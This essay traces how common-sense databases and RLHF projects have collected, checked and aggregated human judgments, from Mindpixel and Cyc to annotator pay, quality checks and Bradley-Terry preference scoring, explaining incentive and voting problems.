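This works well for questions on which everyone agrees, but it rewards dishonesty when a contributor expects to be in the minority. For example, a contributor might believe that people don't enjoy surprise parties but expect 70 percent of the others to say they do. The site pays 10 cents for matching one other contributor, chosen at random. The contributor can expect to earn an average of 3 cents by honestly answering "no", which matches 30 percent of the time, but 7 cents by answering "yes".

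Contributors who privately disagree do better by lying and answering yes. If they all do this, a question that divides people 70 to 30 gets a unanimous answer, and the organisers have no indication that anything has gone wrong.

The Mindpixel text that Molloy posted told contributors to answer "how you think most people will answer", and anyone whose answers differed from the majority's risked losing shares. The truth values collected this way therefore reflect partly what people thought and partly what they thought others would say. These are the same for "Is the sun bigger than my foot?" but may differ a good deal for "does money make you happy?", which was also in the database.

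### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a remedy in the journal Science in 2004, under the title *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*. It asks each person two things: their own answer, and what share of people they expect to give each answer. People earn points for predicting the shares accurately. They also earn points when their own answer turns out to be more common than people predicted:

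```
information score = log( actual share giving the answer
                         / average predicted share )
```

The average here is a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together and takes the matching root.

The method relies on people's reasonable habit of treating their own opinion as some evidence about other people's. Someone who hates surprise parties will usually guess that more people hate them than someone who loves them will. For example, people who believe "no" might predict that 30 percent will say no, while people who believe "yes" might predict that only 15 percent will say no.

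The contributor from before, who privately says no, expects 30 percent of people to say the same. If that is correct, the average prediction for "no" will be about 18 percent, because most of the predictions come from people who believe "yes". "No" is then more common than predicted and scores about 0.49 (using natural logarithms), while "yes", at 70 percent against a predicted 80 or so, scores about −0.14. The honest answer now scores higher. The same is true for people who believe "yes". They expect 85 percent to agree with them, and under that split "yes" scores about 0.03 and "no" about −0.10.

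Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium under certain assumptions, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to lie. There must be enough respondents that one person cannot noticeably shift the averages. Respondents must start with the same beliefs about how opinion might divide, and revise them only in light of their own opinions. They must also care about their scores and expect the others to be honest. Real contributors will meet these conditions only approximately, and few will work through the math, so they may have to trust that honesty is their best strategy.

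The method suits contested opinions better than common sense. If everyone says that people sleep at night and predicts that everyone else will say so too, the answer is exactly as common as expected and its information score is zero. A project collecting a million such facts would have to ask every contributor an extra question and would pay them almost nothing for the right answer. The score also rewards sincere answers whether or not they are true, so an honest majority can still be wrong.

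RLHF projects can run into the original problem when they judge annotators by how often they agree with their colleagues. An annotator who prefers a blunt reply but expects most colleagues to choose a flattering one faces the same choice as the contributor above. If annotators chose the replies they expected their colleagues to choose, the reward model would learn what annotators expect one another to like.

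### Annotators who want to steer the model

Annotators may also lie to move the result toward their own opinion, even when lying doesn't affect their pay. Suppose ten of them rate a reply out of 10 and the developer uses the average. Nine give it 4, and the tenth thinks it deserves 6. An honest 6 brings the average to 4.2, but a dishonest 10 brings it to 4.6, closer to the score the tenth annotator wants.

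Kleine Buening and colleagues proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that existing RLHF methods reward this kind of exaggeration, and that a single strategic annotator can in principle do unlimited damage. They also proved that, in the worst case, any method that makes honesty everyone's best policy does worse than the ideal by a factor equal to the number of annotators. Their method uses a median instead of an average. In the example above, the median stays at 4 whether the tenth annotator reports 6 or 10. Under suitable conditions, the method comes close to rewarding honesty and improves as the number of annotators grows.

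These results concern people who care how the model turns out and know how their answers affect it. Someone paid by the hour to rate replies under a company's guidelines probably thinks more about keeping the job. The worry applies more to public voting, where a developer or campaigner could gain a lot.

### OpenAssistant and the chatbot arenas

Unpaid volunteers have produced training data for chatbots too. LAION, a non-profit research group, organised OpenAssistant to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. Its volunteers wrote messages as both the user and the assistant, and rated and ranked one another's replies. The project's 2023 paper reports 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings from more than 13,500 volunteers. As with Open Mind, the website gave contributors points, and anyone could download the resulting data.

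OpenAssistant shows that people will provide feedback for AI in support of a cause they believe in, and will even do the demanding work of writing good answers. But the project closed in 2023. Commercial developers still needed new judgments for each new model, and volunteers are better suited to a one-time project than to supplying a company indefinitely.

Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, helped to start in 2023, lets contributors use leading chatbots for free. Visitors type a request, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, after which the site reveals the models' names. This format makes voting a small game, and it lets the site collect preferences on questions that people wanted to ask. By early 2024 about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes.

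The arena became a company in 2025 and raised $100 million in its first funding round. Its voters received no shares but kept voting, which suggests they did not much mind. Free use of expensive software seems to be enough for many of them, although Stork had expected people to avoid a project that made somebody else rich. This arrangement affects the data, because visitors vote on the requests they happen to have and do not have to check whether a confident answer is correct.

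### Paid annotators

Developers who need particular judgments on a schedule usually pay for them. Early projects often used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where anyone can post small tasks at a fixed price each. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara et al., 2018) covered 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4 percent earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. Much of the shortfall came from unpaid time, such as searching for tasks and doing work that customers rejected.

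Paying by the task rewards speed, so it is poorly suited to judging long answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI instead screened the contractors it hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Developers have since become more selective, because as chatbots improved, fewer people could tell a good answer from a plausible bad one, especially in medicine, law or advanced mathematics. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, for example. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 annotators, most of them generalists, and said it would increase its number of specialist "AI tutors" tenfold.

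Specialists can earn far more than Mechanical Turk's workers did. Mercor, a company that recruits them for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors, who earned an average of more than $85 an hour and a combined total of over $1.5 million a day. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how much pay varied or how many hours of work a contractor could expect.

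The journalist Varsha Bansal reported in The Guardian in September 2025 on raters who check the answers of Google's AI products through a contractor, GlobalLogic. Their pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for specialists, well above what similar workers earn in Kenya or Colombia. But raters described tightening deadlines, with some tasks cut from 30 minutes to 15, and distressing material that nobody had warned them about. Google replied that the raters work for its suppliers, and that their ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models.

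Bansal also reported, in Wired that month, that more than 200 of these raters had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some believed the company was punishing them for organising, and two had complained to the US National Labor Relations Board. Google said GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions.

In December 2024 and January 2025, former workers sued Scale AI in California, arguing that the company had wrongly treated them as independent contractors, which allowed it to pay them less than the law requires for employees. Scale said it obeyed the law and tried to pay at least a local living wage. Surge AI, one of its main competitors, faced a similar suit in May 2025. That same month, the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation into Scale's pay practices.

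In another suit against Scale, also filed in January 2025, workers alleged psychological harm from having to write and judge prompts about violence and abuse without proper protection. Scale replied that it warned people about sensitive material, let them opt out at any time and gave them access to wellness programmes. Contractors who are paid only for the tasks they do may lose income if they opt out.

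## How bad answers were found and removed

In his dispute with Open Mind's founders in 2000, McKinstry argued that their database would fill with garbage because it had no moderation system. He told them to imagine the discussion site Slashdot without one. By Kushner's account, he also typed statements into the database himself, including "Trees don't have neurons", "Houses don't eat pork" and "McKinstry is competing with Push".

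None of those three statements is false, so a check that only tests for truth would accept them all, even though they are of little use to a program. The projects had to catch honest mistakes, jokes, private remarks and random typing, and a method that catches one of these may miss the others.

### Cyc's reviewers and its inference engine

Cyc guarded against errors mainly by having trained staff write most of its content. Jarrold's *Validation of Intelligence in Large Rule-Based Systems with Common Sense* reports that Cycorp had about 80 full-time employees around 2001. At least half edited the knowledge base as part of their daily work, making about 1,900 edits a day in total. To keep up, the company's Quality Control Group relied on nightly tests. Some checked for faults of form, while others repeated questions that Cyc had once answered correctly, such as "Can human adults run?" If an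 answer had changed, the system could email the specialist responsible, and another program could replay the previous day's edits to find the one that had caused the change.

These tests protect what already works, but new errors can arise from assertions that each look correct. Cyc once inferred that Vienna is wet, because the Danube touches Vienna, the Danube is a liquid, and anything that a liquid touches is wet. A specialist reading those three assertions separately would probably approve them all. Cycorp responded by adding a new term, PartiallyWet.

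To find more conclusions that defied common sense, Jarrold let Cyc run for eight and a half hours, and it made 6,229 deductions. By an informal estimate, between one in a thousand and one in ten defied common sense, so a single run could produce from about six to several hundred errors that someone had to trace and repair. Cyc records the steps of each deduction, so a specialist can see which assertion caused the error.

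The inference engine, the part of Cyc that draws conclusions, could also screen new entries. *Knowledge Begets Knowledge*, by Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues, gives the example of an entry that classes Michael Witbrock, a Cycorp researcher, as lawn furniture. Cyc rejects the entry because it has a rule that no animal is a manufactured product. But the engine can only reject entries that contradict existing knowledge, so it is weakest on subjects that Cyc barely covers, where new entries are most useful. When lightly trained contributors entered information about terrorism, they added tens of thousands of useful assertions and many incorrect ones.

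*Searching for Common Sense*, by Matuszek, Witbrock and colleagues, describes a program that searched the web for facts missing from Cyc and translated them into CycL, producing 1,016 candidates. A consistency check rejected only four, including one that placed Iran to the north of itself. A follow-up web search removed 566, including a claim the consistency check had missed, that the Ku Klux Klan was located in Gillian Anderson. Another 384 were already in Cyc. A human reviewer read the remaining 61 and found 32 true and 29 false.

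A later, larger test gave a similar result. Shah, Schneider and colleagues report in *Automated Population of Cyc* that reviewers accepted 48 percent of the 324 facts that had passed the automatic checks. The reviewers judged only whether each fact was a reasonable reading of its web page, so some accepted facts may still have been false. Many of the errors came from software misreading web pages, and specialists' own entries were presumably far more accurate, but the engine clearly could not replace human reviewers.

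When Cycorp tested software that proposed general rules, a reviewer could check about 20 an hour, and found 7.5 percent correct and another 35 percent usable after minor editing. Witbrock and colleagues found that the standards for a good rule were still mostly implicit after 20 years of writing rules, which they had not expected. They had to write the standards down before reviewers judged rules consistently.

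### Mindpixel's gate

McKinstry had no staff of specialists, so he made the contributors review the items. Each new item needed 20 judges, and contributors had to answer 20 items for every one they submitted, so reviewing kept pace with the collection's growth. Contributors who consistently disagreed with the majority lost standing, and the project eventually excluded them. Contributors also lost standing for submitting items that others could not agree were true or false.

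This works well against people who click at random. Someone who flips a coin on 20 clear-cut items has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of matching the majority on 18 or more. It should also discourage opinions, such as one contributor's submission, "Is the Mindpixel project just a scam to make Chris McKinstry famous?" Jokes with an obvious answer are harder to stop. Nearly everyone would answer no to another submission, "Does Wired magazine mostly write about different types of wire?", so it would pass as common sense.

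The gate's main weakness is that it treats the majority as correct. For example, many people wrongly believe that the colour red enrages bulls, which react to the movement of the cape and can barely distinguish its colour. If an item stated this belief, a zoologist who answered "false" would be penalised, while people who shared the mistake would not. A widely held stereotype would also pass. The penalties would give the zoologist a reason to answer "true" next time, much as payment for agreement did.

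### Open Mind's filtering and the 2002 evaluation

Open Mind's first site accepted whatever volunteers typed, and the organisers filtered the collection by hand. Reviewers in a later study managed about ten short statements a minute. At that speed, one person would need roughly four months of full-time work to read the 400,000 items Open Mind had in 2002.

Singh and his colleagues evaluated the collection that year. They sampled 3,245 items, and seven judges rated 3,009 of them. The judges marked 12.3 percent as garbage, and the mean truth rating was 4.28 out of 5. According to Havasi and colleagues, the judges considered three quarters of the statements largely true and more than four fifths largely objective and sensible, and thought people would know 84 percent of them by high school.

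McKinstry was therefore partly right. If the sample was representative, a collection of 400,000 items contained nearly 50,000 pieces of garbage, enough to cause errors in any program that used them without checking. But most of the collection was sound, even though the site did not screen contributions. Most people who visit a website to teach a computer common sense seem to try to do so. Open Mind's reputation for rubbish persisted anyway. In *commonsense*, Flanagan (2005) mentions bloggers and researchers who thought it had too many garbage entries to be effective.

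For the next version, Singh's team planned three checks:

- **Catch trials** are items with known answers, slipped in among the others to test whether a contributor is careful and honest. They work only while contributors cannot recognise them, and they say little about how someone handles a borderline case.
- **Peer review** has volunteers judge one another's entries. It scales better than review by staff, but it uses time that volunteers could have spent adding new facts, and reviewers may be stricter or more lenient than the organisers intended.
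- **Trust ratings** give more weight to people with a good record. A newcomer has no record, and a malicious contributor can behave well until the rating is high.

The checks support one another to some extent. For example, a project can use catch trials to identify trustworthy reviewers, who can then judge entries that have no prepared answer.

### ConceptNet's score

The 2007 version of ConceptNet gave every link a score, starting at 1 for the person who entered the original sentence. Each additional person who independently entered the same fact added a point, and visitors to Open Mind Commons could add or subtract a point by voting. Commons ignored links with scores of zero or below when it drew analogies.

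The weight of a positive score grew with its logarithm, so an increase from 50 to 100 added no more weight than an increase from 1 to 2. Havasi and colleagues counted 101 people who had entered "Dogs are a kind of animal". Without the logarithm, a few facts like this would have overwhelmed equally true ones that fewer people had entered.

One vote against a new link was enough to take it out of use. This made it easy to remove nonsense such as "A garage is for asdfghjkl", but a careless or hostile visitor could remove a good fact just as easily. If nobody voted, the nonsense kept its starting score of 1 and continued to count as reliable. That must have happened often, because most points came from repeated entries, not from votes. A score of 1 could also mean that ten people had checked the link and split evenly, so it didn't show whether anyone had checked the link at all.

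### Repetition as evidence of quality

Repeated entries supplied most of the points, so the score was useful only if repetition was a good sign of quality. Chklovski and Gil (2005), in *An Analysis of Knowledge Collected from Volunteer Contributors*, tested this with data from Learner2, a kiosk in a travelling museum exhibition about robots. Over six months, visitors of all ages completed templates such as the one about the parts of a car. Software discarded about a quarter of the entries because it could not find them in a large dictionary. They then took the 6,658 entries about the parts of 326 everyday objects, which contained 2,088 different statements. Three judges rated a sample of 869 statements on a four-point scale from "is not" to "is" a part.

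| Times visitors entered the statement | Number of different statements | Share that most judges accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 1,353 | 60.0% |
| Twice | 266 | 82.8% |
| Three times | 119 | 87.4% |
| Four times | 79 | 90.6% |
| Five or more times | 271 | 97.5% |

Counting how often visitors entered a statement was particularly useful for finding nonsense. *Towards Managing Knowledge Collection from Volunteer Contributors* (Chklovski and Gil, 2005) reports that about 25 statements in the sample were plainly absurd, such as the claim that a chicken is part of a knife. Visitors had entered most of these only once and none more than three times.

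Keeping only statements that visitors had entered at least twice would raise the share of acceptable statements from 70.5 to 89.8 percent, but it would also discard more than half of the acceptable statements. About 810 of the statements entered once were acceptable, compared with about 660 of the repeated ones. Statements entered once therefore need checking by another person, and asking someone to judge them is quicker than waiting for another visitor to enter the same statement.

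Repetition also wasted effort, since 68.6 percent of the visitors' entries added nothing new. Visitors reported 136 times that a hammer has a handle, but nobody mentioned that a car has a radiator. The judges accepted every sampled statement with 15 or more entries, so the last hundred or so reports about the hammer were unnecessary. Chklovski and Gil suggested steering people away from the most common answers once the system had collected them.

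The percentages in the table depend on who was judging. The most lenient judge accepted 85.5 percent of the sampled statements, and the strictest accepted 65.8 percent. The researchers proposed giving reviewers some items with known answers, to "evaluate the evaluators".

### Weighted voting and the Dawid-Skene method

Simple voting can correct many errors when people make mistakes independently. If each person is right 70 percent of the time, a majority of three is right about 78 percent of the time and a majority of eleven about 92 percent. In *Cheap and Fast – But Is It Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues found that matching an expert on several language tasks took an average of only four non-experts per item.

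Simple voting ignores differences in reliability, though. Suppose that a statement is as likely to be true as false before anyone judges it. One rater, who is right 90 percent of the time, says "true". Two others, who are each right 60 percent of the time, say "false". The majority says "false", but a weighted vote multiplies the chances of getting these three answers in each case:

```
If the statement is true:    0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
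If the statement is false:   0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

Probability of "true" = 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8
```

The statement is therefore probably true. It would take six of the weaker raters, all saying "false", to outweigh the stronger one.

This calculation requires knowing how reliable each rater is. Catch trials can measure that, but somebody has to prepare them. The statisticians Dawid and Skene found a way to do without known answers in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), which they applied to several anaesthetists' assessments of the same patients. For true-or-false items, a common version of the method works as follows:

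1. Treat the share of raters who call each item true as a first estimate of the probability that it is true.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate how often each rater is right, separately for true items and false ones.
3. Use the raters' estimated reliability to recalculate the probability that each item is true, as in the example above.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

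The separate estimates in the second step make it possible to detect raters who give the same answer to everything. Someone who always says "true" will be right about most statements in a database that is mostly true, but is as likely to say "true" about a false statement as about a true one, so the method gives their answers no weight.

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that, given an item's true answer, one rater's mistake does not make another's more likely. Suppose ten raters who are each right 60 percent of the time say a statement is false, and one who is right 90 percent of the time says it is true. If their errors are independent, the statement is about 86 percent likely to be false. But if all ten copied their answer from the same website, which is right 60 percent of the time, they should count as only one rater, and the statement is about 86 percent likely to be true.

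Shared errors also distort the estimates of reliability, because the method bases them on patterns of agreement. If most raters believe the same myths about bulls and other animals, the method will rate the zoologist as unreliable and give that person's answers less weight on other items too. Recruiting more raters who believe the same myths would only make the wrong estimates look more certain.

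### Screening and auditing annotators

A false assertion in Cyc stays there until somebody finds it, but one careless preference comparison among many thousands does little harm. Checks on annotators therefore matter most for mistakes that many annotators share, which standard RLHF does not correct.

OpenAI screened the people who would provide InstructGPT's training data. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the pass mark was roughly 75 percent agreement with the researchers. They also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers graded, with a pass mark of about 6 out of 7. This screening removes careless candidates, but where a comparison has no right answer, it also selects people who share the researchers' tastes.

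The screening may not have made annotators more consistent. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, and those annotators agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for the screened group. Agreement is only a rough measure of quality, however.

For their 2022 assistant, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mainly spot-checked crowdworkers' writing rather than selecting workers by agreement. They later found that the crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers only about 63 percent of the time. Training on the data still made the assistant noticeably more helpful, which suggests that many noisy comparisons can be enough.

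Entrance tests also cannot guarantee careful work afterwards. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compared people with language models at marking the exact passages in a text that belong to a given category, such as errors. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task made about as many mistakes as the models.

Projects can keep testing annotators with hidden items, the catch trials that Open Mind planned. An item might pair a correct answer to a simple sum with an incorrect one. If the pass mark is eight out of ten such items, someone choosing at random has about a 5 percent chance of passing, while someone who is right 90 percent of the time has a 93 percent chance. Hidden items are much better at detecting inattention than poor judgment, because a fair item needs an indisputable answer. An annotator can pass them all and still be unable to spot a subtle error in a medical answer.

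Audits can cover those harder cases. A more experienced person rereads some of the work and corrects or returns it. For Llama 2, Meta had content managers review the answers that annotators wrote and approve only those that met its guidelines. Auditing is the nearest equivalent to Cyc's review by specialists and has the same drawback, since each audit takes the time of someone skilled enough to do the original task.

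### Annotators who paste in chatbot answers

Most of these checks assume that bad work is easy to recognize. Since 2022, annotators have been able to paste a task into a chatbot and submit its reply, which is usually fluent and often correct. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34 percent of participants on Prolific admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions. The real share could be higher, since people may be reluctant to admit it.

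Projects can discourage workers from using chatbots by telling them not to, disabling copying and pasting, or showing the task as an image. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* concludes that these measures reduce chatbot use but do not end it. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that around 30 percent of crowdworkers used a language model for a summarising task when nobody had told them not to. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so cut the share by about half. But summaries from workers who had been asked not to use one contained less of the essential information, so a project that prevents chatbot use may get worse answers.

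Hidden test items offer little protection, because chatbots can answer them too. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood describes a program he built to complete online surveys without human help. It passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks.

For some tasks, it may not matter who produced the answer. If an annotator is asked whether a car has a radiator, a correct answer from a chatbot is as useful as one from a person, although the project could have paid less by querying the chatbot directly. But a developer who asks which of two replies people prefer wants to know what people think. A chatbot's choice is at best a prediction of that, and training on it can give the new model the chatbot's biases, such as favoring long answers.

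Bad preference comparisons are also especially hard to detect. A written answer may contain phrases that suggest a chatbot wrote it, but a click looks the same whether the annotator read both replies or asked a chatbot which was better. If many annotators consult the same chatbot, they will agree with one another unusually often, so the Dawid-Skene method may rate them as the most reliable.

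## What was done when contributors disagreed

Majority votes, screening tests and the Dawid-Skene method all treat a dissenting answer as a probable mistake. That makes sense for "Is the sun bigger than my foot?", but careful people can disagree about a question like Mindpixel's "Is murder sometimes justifiable?", which had a truth value of 0.6.

A Cyc specialist could record conflicting views in separate microtheories. Mindpixel kept the share of people who judged each statement "true". Standard RLHF gives each reply a single score, so disagreement between annotators is reflected only in the gap between two replies' scores.

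### Separate contexts in Cyc

Lenat recalls that his Cyc team at first stripped assertions of their context as far as possible and put them all in one pool. But even simple facts depend on circumstances. People can usually see one another's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery, and in total darkness they can see neither. Cyc's writers therefore began to attach each assertion to a context, called a microtheory, with stated assumptions, such as that there is enough light and that everyone involved is healthy and sighted. "You cannot see anything" could then be true in the dark without contradicting the assertion about noses.

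*Microtheories v2* explains that each microtheory has to be consistent, but the whole collection does not. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts, and according to Lenat and Marcus some of them contain the beliefs of a particular person or group. A specialist could record that one group thinks murder is sometimes justifiable and another thinks it never is, and the program could reason from either view.

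This method works best when the specialist knows why people disagree. One person may take "murder" to mean any deliberate killing, including in self-defence, while another takes it to mean wrongful killing, which by definition cannot be justified. The specialist can resolve this disagreement by giving each meaning its own microtheory. If nobody knows the reason for a disagreement, the specialist can only list who believes what, which does not show how common each belief is.

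The specialist also has to choose a context for every new assertion, and the program has to choose one for every question. In *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, Lenat (1998) tried to make these choices easier by placing contexts along twelve dimensions. But a user who asks only whether murder can be justified has not specified a context.

### Truth values and hesitation

Mindpixel's truth values record what share of people hold a view, but not why or how firmly they hold it. A value of 0.6 could come from a crowd in which 60 percent are sure of "yes" and 40 percent are sure of "no", or from one in which everyone is unsure but leans slightly towards "yes".

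An experiment published two years after McKinstry's death gives some evidence about this. In *Action Dynamics Reveal Parallel Competition in Decision Making*, McKinstry, Dale and Spivey (2008) played 11 Mindpixel questions over headphones to 141 college-age participants. Besides the murder question, they included "Should you brush your teeth everyday?" (truth value 1.0), "Is the sky ever green?" (0.3) and "Is a thousand more than a billion?" (0). Participants started each question with the cursor at the bottom of the screen and clicked "yes" or "no" in the top corners, while the computer recorded its path.

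The paths were most disordered for the questions that divided the crowd most evenly. The researchers measured disorder with sample entropy, which is higher when fewer of the stretches of movement that match for three steps still match at the fourth. If 90 out of 100 still match, the entropy is about 0.11, and if only 50 do, it is 0.69. The result suggests that many participants were somewhat drawn to both answers on the murder question, although each clicked only one. The evidence is weak because it rests on 11 questions, few of them near the middle of the range. A question that takes more thought might also make the hand less steady, even if the person isn't drawn to both answers.

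The effect was clearer for "no" answers. On questions that most people reject, participants moved the mouse more slowly, and its path curved further towards "yes". They apparently had to overcome a tendency to accept the statement. If Mindpixel's contributors had the same tendency, some truth values were probably a little too high, especially for items they answered in a hurry.

Each participant heard each question only once, so the experiment cannot show whether the hesitant ones would have answered differently on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this for chatbot replies by asking 10 people to repeat their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same reply both times in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9 percent when they had first called a reply "much better" and 58.6 percent when they had called it "slightly better". A person with an 80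 percent chance of picking a particular reply each time, independently of their earlier choice, would also match that choice 68 percent of the time.

The instability can be much more extreme. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" answered by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm, and a differently worded request for much the same thing 0. In one dataset, 16.7 percent of ratings for equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points.

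Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these answers do not express a preference. People asked to rate a greeting will give a number, though they may have no opinion of it. In other cases, people form an opinion on the spot, based on what they happen to notice. One annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

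### One score for each reply

RLHF usually turns comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. The probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))
```

The probability is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. Conversely, the difference is the natural logarithm of the odds. If 60 percent of annotators prefer A, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the difference is ln 1.5, about 0.405.

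The difference is 0.405 whether everybody is unsure and picks A 60 percent of the time, or 60 percent of people always pick A and 40 percent always pick B. A developer could tell these crowds apart by asking the same people again. People in the unsure crowd would repeat their first answer only 52 percent of the time, while those in the divided crowd always would. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that in the most widely used RLHF datasets, people rarely rate the same reply twice.

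When several annotators judge a pair of replies, developers usually record only the majority's choice, so a 60–40 split looks the same as a unanimous vote. For their 2022 assistant, Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

### Why the majority's favourite can lose

With more than two replies, a single score can also produce a surprising winner. Suppose a chatbot can answer a question with a joke (A), plainly (B), or plainly but with a small mistake (C). Sixty percent of annotators enjoy the joke and rank the replies A, B, C. The other 40 percent dislike jokes so much that they prefer a small mistake to a joke, so they rank the replies B, C, A.

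If 60 percent of annotators prefer A to both B and C, all of them prefer B to C, and they compare every pair equally often, B gets the highest score even though a majority prefers A. Adding each option's win rates against the other two gives 1.4 for B (0.4 + 1.0), 1.2 for A (0.6 + 0.6), and 0.4 for C (0.4 + 0).

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. At the best fit, the wins that the model predicts for each reply add up to the wins that the reply actually had. Raising a reply's score raises its predicted wins against every rival, so the reply with the most wins must have the highest score. In this case, B finishes about 0.31 ahead of A, and the individual predictions are quite wrong:

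| Comparison | Annotators' actual choices | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved the general result that when annotators differ in ways missing from the reward model's input, the model ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting method that gives a candidate a point for every rival that each voter ranks below it. The proof assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often, and the ranking can change if they do not. In the joke example, A would win if annotators compared A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, or if the chatbot had never produced C.

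A developer who wants a chatbot that few people dislike might well choose B, because nobody ranks it last, while 40 percent of people rank A last. But developers who use the standard method may not realise that they have adopted a voting rule, or that a reply nobody ranks first can determine which reply wins.

Comparisons also do not record how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose, with invented numbers, that including this information lowers satisfaction by one point for 80 percent of users and raises it by 50 points for the other 20 percent. Average satisfaction would rise by 9.2 points, but 80 percent of comparisons would favor leaving the information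 out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can reliably recover the average value of replies from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The standard method does rank replies by their average value when annotators' differences affect every reply in the same random way. The researchers also caution that a system that gives full weight to strong feelings could be dangerous if it favours people with the most extreme preferences.

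### Measuring agreement

Agreement was 72.6 percent among Ouyang and colleagues' screened annotators, 63 percent in Bai and colleagues' study, and 76.6 percent among the judges of Learner2's museum data. These figures come from different tasks and compare different people, so they do not show which project had the best judges.

Some agreement is luck. Two raters who each say "yes" at random 90 percent of the time will both say "yes" 81 percent of the time and both say "no" 1 percent of the time. They therefore agree 82 percent of the time without reading anything. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

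```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

The two random raters have a kappa of 0. If each had said "yes" only half the time, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and the same 82 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.64.

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI models, rather than human contributors, judged whether source documents supported legal answers. They agreed 84.3 percent of the time, but 86 percent of the answers received the same label, "fully supported", so chance alone would produce agreement of about 75 percent.

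Agreement rates also depend on the number of options. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports that its researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time when choosing the best of four outputs. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reports 73 percent agreement between researchers choosing the better of two summaries. If chance agreement was 25 percent with four options and 50 percent with two, kappa is about 0.47 in the earlier study and 0.46 in the later one, so agreement beyond chance was about the same in both.

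Agreement rates are not always comparable even after correcting for chance, because some pairs are harder to judge than others. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed about 65 percent of the time on the hardest pairs and 80 percent on the easiest. A project can therefore raise its agreement rate by including more pairs with an obvious winner or by removing pairs that divide people. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports substantial agreement (0.701 on Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic that corrects for chance), but its annotators were a small group of PhD students with explicit criteria, and the project discarded 15 percent of its samples because the annotators could not reach a consensus.

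### Should developers remove disagreement?

Some disagreement comes from error. When the researchers in Stiennon et al. discussed their choices with one another, their agreement rose to about 95 percent. Some may have given way to a more confident colleague, but many had presumably missed something. Taking the majority choice of three annotators also raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent.

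Contradictory data can also lead a reward model to rely on superficial features such as text format. This happened in early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) that mixed pairs with opposite preferences. One remedy was to state in advance which kind of preference applied to each pair. Cyc's specialists did something similar when they wrote down the assumptions under which a claim holds.

Removing inconsistent annotators is riskier. Ghafouri and colleagues found that it reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Part of that link may be an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency could then select strict annotators rather than reliable ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say that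 nobody has yet shown that such filtering produces better reward models.

The strongest evidence for keeping disagreement comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of two datasets where several people judged each pair of replies. Annotators preferred different replies in 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. The researchers looked for causes in samples of these pairs, allowing more than one per pair. Length contributed to 38 percent of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2, while errors in the replies contributed to 14 and 24 percent.

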